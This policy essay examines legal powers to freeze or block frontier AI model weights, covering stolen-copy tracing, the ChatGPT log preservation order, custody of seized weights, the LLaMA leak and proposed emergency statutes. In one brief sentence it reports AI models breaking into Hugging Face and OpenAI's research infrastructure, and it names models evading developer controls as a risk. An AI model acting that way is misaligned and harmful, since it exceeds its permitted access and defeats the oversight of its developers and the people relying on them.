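A developer may know only the internet address of a server that holds a stolen copy of its model. Public registries usually show within minutes which network the address belongs to. But the network's operator may have rented the machine to a reseller, who rented it to a customer using a false name. Tracing the customer could take several disclosure orders, so the first order should go to whoever physically controls the machine.

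That company should disconnect the server from the internet but leave it switched on. Cutting the power would also stop any copying, but it would erase the memory, which may contain the key to an encrypted disk. The company should then preserve the disk and hand over the customer's payment and login records, along with any traffic records that show where large files went.

Disconnecting the server warns the thief, so investigators may want to watch it first. Waiting makes sense if the copy has been there for weeks and the traffic might lead them to other copies, but it is a bad idea if someone is downloading the model at that moment.

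The developer may also find it hard to prove that the server holds its model. If the developer can only send the model questions, similar answers are weak evidence, because a rival could have trained a different model on the developer's outputs. A file on the disk with the same hash as the developer's weights would prove the match. If the hashes differ, an expert can compare the weights directly, since fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

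If the server holding the stolen model is in the same country, a well-prepared developer might get it disconnected within a day. If it is abroad, the developer needs a local court, a cooperative hosting company or help from the police. Around 80 countries belong to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to staff a contact point around the clock. One member can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares a formal request. This preserves evidence but doesn't stop the thief from using or copying the model. Russia and China have not joined, and some hosting companies advertise that they ignore complaints.

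By the time the server goes offline, the thief may have made other copies that left no trace in the records. The order could still help identify the thief and disable one copy, but nobody could be sure that the order had stopped the model from spreading.

### What preserving the ChatGPT logs cost

Someone also has to preserve the evidence in each of these situations, which can be expensive if the order is too broad. In their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers argued that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and wanted users' conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but on 13 May her *Order* (2025) required it to keep all the conversations it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion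 or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI (2025) wrote to her the next day that compliance was "not a switch-flip", because it required engineering work, infrastructure changes and more computing power. The company had 300 million weekly users and said the work would take "months of engineering time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*.

OpenAI also argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it already kept. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued on 16 May, responded with the example of a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many users did this, the remaining conversations would give a misleading picture. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reported that District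 Judge Sidney Stein accepted a similar inference in June and left the order in place.

The order affected people who had no part in the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it covered free and most paid ChatGPT accounts and many businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models. Two weeks after the order, Wang clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. OpenAI stored the conversations separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team.

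OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September, after 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) no longer required OpenAI to keep saved conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, except those of certain accounts linked to listed websites. OpenAI still had to keep the other conversations it had already saved.

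Examining stored conversations required further work and raised privacy risks. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations from OpenAI's archive, and the parties later agreed on 20 million. In its objection to handing them over, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had to retrieve and decompress each conversation, then remove names, contact details and similar identifiers. Private details could still remain, such as a user's account of their finances or immigration status. OpenAI cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant to their claims. In a sample of 20 million, that would be between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

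OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the request look excessive. Conversations with no copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT lawfully. The court ordered the company to produce the whole sample, and that decision was upheld in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs two months later.

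Preserving weights is far cheaper. A large cloud company charges roughly $25 a month to store a terabyte, enough for the trillion-weight model. Weights contain no archive of users' conversations, although a model can memorise some personal information from its training data. Most of the cost and loss of privacy would come from preserving the records associated with the weights. Investigators tracing a copy need to know who opened the files and where the files went, but rarely what customers asked the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve telemetry, which an official might take to include customers' prompts unless the term is defined more narrowly.

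### Looking after seized weights

When an official copies the weights as evidence, the copy creates another place they can be stolen from. Even if officers seize the only copy, they may move it to a less secure building. In August 2025, the US federal courts disclosed sophisticated cyberattacks on the system that holds their case files, including sealed ones. Developers also have trouble protecting their own systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure.

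People can also damage evidence by accident. During the copyright lawsuit, OpenAI gave the Times's side computers for examining its data, and in 2024 the Times accused OpenAI of destroying some of their work. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, however, states that the Times had asked for a change to one machine, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was storing its searches, and that no data was lost. Whoever was at fault, a similar mistake with seized weights could alter the only copy held as evidence or connect it to the internet.

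The safest course is usually to leave the weights where they are, lock them and give officials the hash. If the court needs its own copy, an independent expert can encrypt one onto a drive, give the drive to the court and leave the key with someone else, so that a thief would need to steal both to read the weights. Anyone examining the weights should use a machine with no network connection. The order should set a date for destroying the copy.

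In the OpenAI case, the *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) records the parties' request to keep highly confidential source code under a separate order. Model weights would need at least as much protection, because a thief could run a stolen copy right away.

### After the weights are public

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so no single company could take the files down.

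On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. Ten days later, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the leaked weights. GitHub removed the program, but this did not affect the copies people already had.

A court order might have done more in the first few hours, when only a few people had complete copies. BitTorrent users can see the internet addresses of the people they exchange pieces with, so investigators could have asked internet providers to identify those people. But investigators would have had to reach everyone with a copy before any of them passed the files on.

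An order can make a model harder to use even after its weights are public. A court could bar hosting sites from offering the files and cloud companies from selling access to the model. This would deter casual users, but not a criminal group with its own hardware.

At that point, freezing the developer's own copy would no longer contain the model and could make matters worse, because the developer needs to run the model to find out what it can do and to help others defend against it.

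## Whether regulators need the power in advance, and in what form

The argument for a new power is that someone can copy a model faster than a court can act, and once a copy is out, nobody can get it back. Regulators may also have no right to ask a court to act, and officials who lack a suitable power will use an unsuitable one, as Commerce did in June. If all of this is true, legislators should create the power before an emergency, but some parts of the argument are much stronger than others.

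### How fast a judge can act

Copying model weights takes less time than an ordinary lawsuit, but judges can act quickly on urgent applications. The judge in the PreIPO case froze the company's assets the day after the SEC applied. The judge in DEBT Box heard the SEC the day after he received the case, though taking longer would have been better.

Police can get warrants even faster. In *Missouri v. McNeely*, a 2013 Supreme Court case about blood tests for suspected drunk drivers, Chief Justice Roberts noted that at least 30 states accepted electronic applications. Judges in one Kansas county had emailed signed warrants back in less than 15 minutes, and judges elsewhere had issued them in as little as five minutes.

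A police officer can explain the evidence against a drunk driver in a few lines, but an agency that wanted to freeze weights would have to explain what the model can do, where the copies are and why it should not just phone the developer. There seem to be no figures on how long duty judges, who hear urgent applications outside court hours, take to decide such complicated applications. They would probably need a few hours if the agency had prepared a draft order, and a day or two if it hadn't.

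Most of the delay comes before a judge is involved. xAI, for example, took 17 days to discover that an engineer had allegedly copied its files. An official who could sign an order without going to court might save an hour or two. That would help if a transfer was already under way, but it would make little difference to a release planned for next week and none to a copy completed last month.

### Who has the right to ask

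A better reason for legislation is that regulators lack a right to apply for a freeze. Even if a judge is available at midnight, the court can do little for an agency with no legal claim. An English freezing injunction protects a claim for money, only the owner of a trade secret can obtain an American trade-secret seizure, and the US Commerce Department can issue a temporary denial order only to prevent an export violation.

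In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, surveyed existing American laws that might fill such gaps. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* gave "no" as the short answer to whether the government could track and license advanced models without new legislation. It ranked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, as the most useful. The Biden administration had used that law to make developers report who possessed their model weights and how they protected them. This information would help anyone carrying out a freeze, but President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement in January 2025.

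The same law lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The survey suggested that officials could, in theory, order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. But no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and an order to work on something else would not stop anyone from copying files. The survey deliberately included unlikely options, such as a 1934 emergency power over devices that emit radio waves.

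The International Emergency Economic Powers Act may come closest to authorizing a freeze. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block property in which a foreigner has an interest, even while it is investigating. That might stop a sale of weights to a foreign buyer. It would be much less useful against an American developer that planned to publish its model or sell it to another American company. The developer could also argue, as Legion did in June, that the exemption for informational materials applies.

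### What officials do without a suitable power

Rozenshtein called the June directive a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and imposed the order with "no due process for the affected company". He thinks this was a serious problem even if the government was right about the danger.

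Bullock's better argument for acting early is that an agency can't build up the expertise for complicated technical regulation in days or even months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Kessler credited with the June evaluation, had about 30 staff and received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. Even if Congress were frightened enough to pass an emergency law in a week, it could not staff the agency in that time.

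One bad episode is weak evidence that improvised powers work worse than planned ones. In the DEBT Box case, the SEC had a long-established power and a settled procedure, and it still misled a judge. A statute can't make officials careful, but it can require someone outside the agency to examine the evidence by a set date, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

The harm can't be undone with model weights either, which is a much better argument for a freeze than for a shutdown. Leaving a dangerous model running can also cause irreversible harm if someone uses it in an attack, but a shutdown immediately hurts every innocent user.

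### The case against

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued after the June order that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check serial numbers and visit a warehouse, but anyone with an email address can sign up for an online service and hide their location. This is a good argument against sorting a model's users by nationality. It applies less well to weights that are still with their developer, because those files are stored on disks in buildings that officials can find. However, officials could not rule out copying by checking that the original files are still there, as they could check for a stolen missile.

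R Street also fears that officials will use such a power again, under this administration or a later one, against any company that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this fear more plausible, although the courts have disagreed about who was right.

A narrow power would be safer than the vague one officials already have, as its supporters usually reply, but only if it replaces the vague one. Otherwise an official who can't meet the new statute's conditions will send another export letter. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is therefore worth keeping, although its drafters need to decide whether it covers moving and storing weights.

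Mistakes can also hurt people who defend computer systems. R Street cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the June order and thought the testers had asked Fable the questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) add in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such orders push foreign customers towards Chinese models that they can download and keep. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have built the model long before, but the order gave it a persuasive sales pitch. Graylin and Rosenwasser would still regulate American models by reviewing them at home, but would keep them open to the world.

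A freeze that lets the model keep running poses much less risk to customers. It could still do damage if it stopped a developer from moving its weights to a safer data centre or opening a new one when demand rose.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that officials should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that outside testing had found unacceptably dangerous. The power would cover only risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make those dangers worse. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". By contrast, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's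 *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and it leaked in October. Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model. The order could last 45 days, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The judge could grant it only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

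The draft infuriated some safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against favouritism. The list of permitted risks is harder to defend for a freeze, because officials may learn that weights are about to move before they know exactly what the model could do.

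In November, Amodei rejected a general pause but called for legislation to slow development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses with many small custom models could not.

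Sacks had been a little more accommodating about the October draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He feared that its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. Rijo reports that the draft also had a $500 million revenue test. If the draft covers only companies that meet both tests, most start-ups should be exempt.

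His objection is strongest against regular audits and testing, which cost money every year. The power to order an emergency freeze costs a company almost nothing until someone uses it. Congress could therefore exempt small companies from the audits and still let a judge freeze their weights. The freeze power would need to cover small companies because a start-up with no revenue can send a dangerous model abroad as easily as Anthropic can.

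### Three ways to divide the decision

A judge could decide before anyone freezes the weights, as with a trade-secret seizure. An official could decide alone and leave the developer to challenge the order later, as under the FRONTIER Act. Or an official could act immediately, but the order would expire unless a judge confirmed it within a fixed time.

American law already uses the last arrangement for emergency surveillance. The government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it can wiretap a suspected spy. Under 50 U.S.C. 1805(e), the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap first if there is no time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and submit a full application within seven days. If the judge refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the surveillance must stop and the government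 generally can't use what it learned.

| | Judge decides first: trade-secret seizure | Official decides, court reviews later: FRONTIER Act | Official acts, judge confirms: emergency surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Federal judge | Secretary of Commerce | Attorney General, then a surveillance-court judge |
| Trigger | Extraordinary circumstances, and an ordinary order would fail | Preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | No time to get an order, and facts that would justify one |
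| Duration | Until a hearing, normally within 7 days | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | Up to 7 days without a judge's order |
| Burden of proof | On the owner, before the seizure and again at the hearing | On Commerce, which must show "adequate evidence" at its own hearing | On the government, which must show probable cause |
| Compensation | Damages from the owner, who must give security | None | Limited claims for unlawful surveillance |
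| Penalty for misleading the decision-maker | Perjury, for false sworn statements | General criminal law on false statements to federal agencies | Perjury, for false sworn statements |
| Reach over intermediaries | Weak, because the target must possess the property and be at fault | Those who know of the order and join in the restricted activity; storage is unclear | Communications companies must help, and are protected from lawsuits if they do |

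The FRONTIER Act's arrangement is the riskiest for the developer, because weeks can pass before a judge considers the evidence. The Treasury's power to block property during an investigation carries a similar risk. In February 2006 it blocked the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of links to Hamas. Three and a half years later, in August 2009, a federal judge, James Carr, held that the Treasury had needed a warrant based on probable cause and had given the charity too little notice of the case against it. Courts in Washington had earlier interpreted the power more broadly, but a charity can't easily wait that long to learn which interpretation is right.

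If the seven-day confirmation deadline had applied to Lutnick's letter, the government would have had to put its evidence before a judge by 19 June, 11 days before it lifted the controls. The government could no longer have relied on Anthropic's need to settle quickly.

Emergency surveillance also shows how such limits weaken. In 1978 Congress allowed emergency surveillance to run for 24 hours without a court order. It extended the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency authorisations after the September 2001 attacks, over three times as many as in the previous 23 years. Court confirmation can become a formality. The surveillance court rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although judges sent others back for changes. In 2019 the Justice Department's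 inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four successful applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

Page could not correct those errors because he did not know about the applications. The arrangement is much safer for freezes on weights than for wiretaps because a developer knows about a freeze as soon as it receives the order, and its lawyers can attend the confirmation hearing.

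### A freeze that a judge must confirm

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. This process is sensible for a jailbreak, but an order to freeze weights would have to come before the review, because someone could finish copying them within minutes.

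The safest rule would require officials to go to a judge first whenever there is time, by telephone if necessary. An official could act alone only with specific evidence that the holder of the weights was about to move them, or had already started, and that the transfer would finish before a judge could answer. The order should prohibit copying and transferring the weights but let the model keep running. It could expire after two or three days unless a judge confirmed it with the developer present. The agency should not be able to reissue it on the same facts.

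The order should bind cloud companies and file hosts from the moment they receive it, and protect them from lawsuits for obeying. The agency could pay their reasonable costs, as the FSA agreed to do in *Sinaloa*. Unlimited liability for the developer's losses might make officials too cautious, but the agency could fairly pay if it had misled the judge or had no reasonable grounds for seeking the order. The agency should have to disclose the facts that help the developer, and lose the order if it deliberately leaves out an important one. None of the laws in the table has that last rule, though English judges have applied a stricter version to freezing injunctions for decades.

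Officials should also have to tell the judge about any promises they obtain from the developer while the order is in force, even if they withdraw the order before the hearing.

Britain may need less than this. Its High Court already has a duty judge available at night, and its financial regulator has a statutory right to ask for injunctions. Parliament could give an AI regulator the same right and let the duty judge decide first. The regulator would then need the power to act without a judge only when a transfer had already begun.
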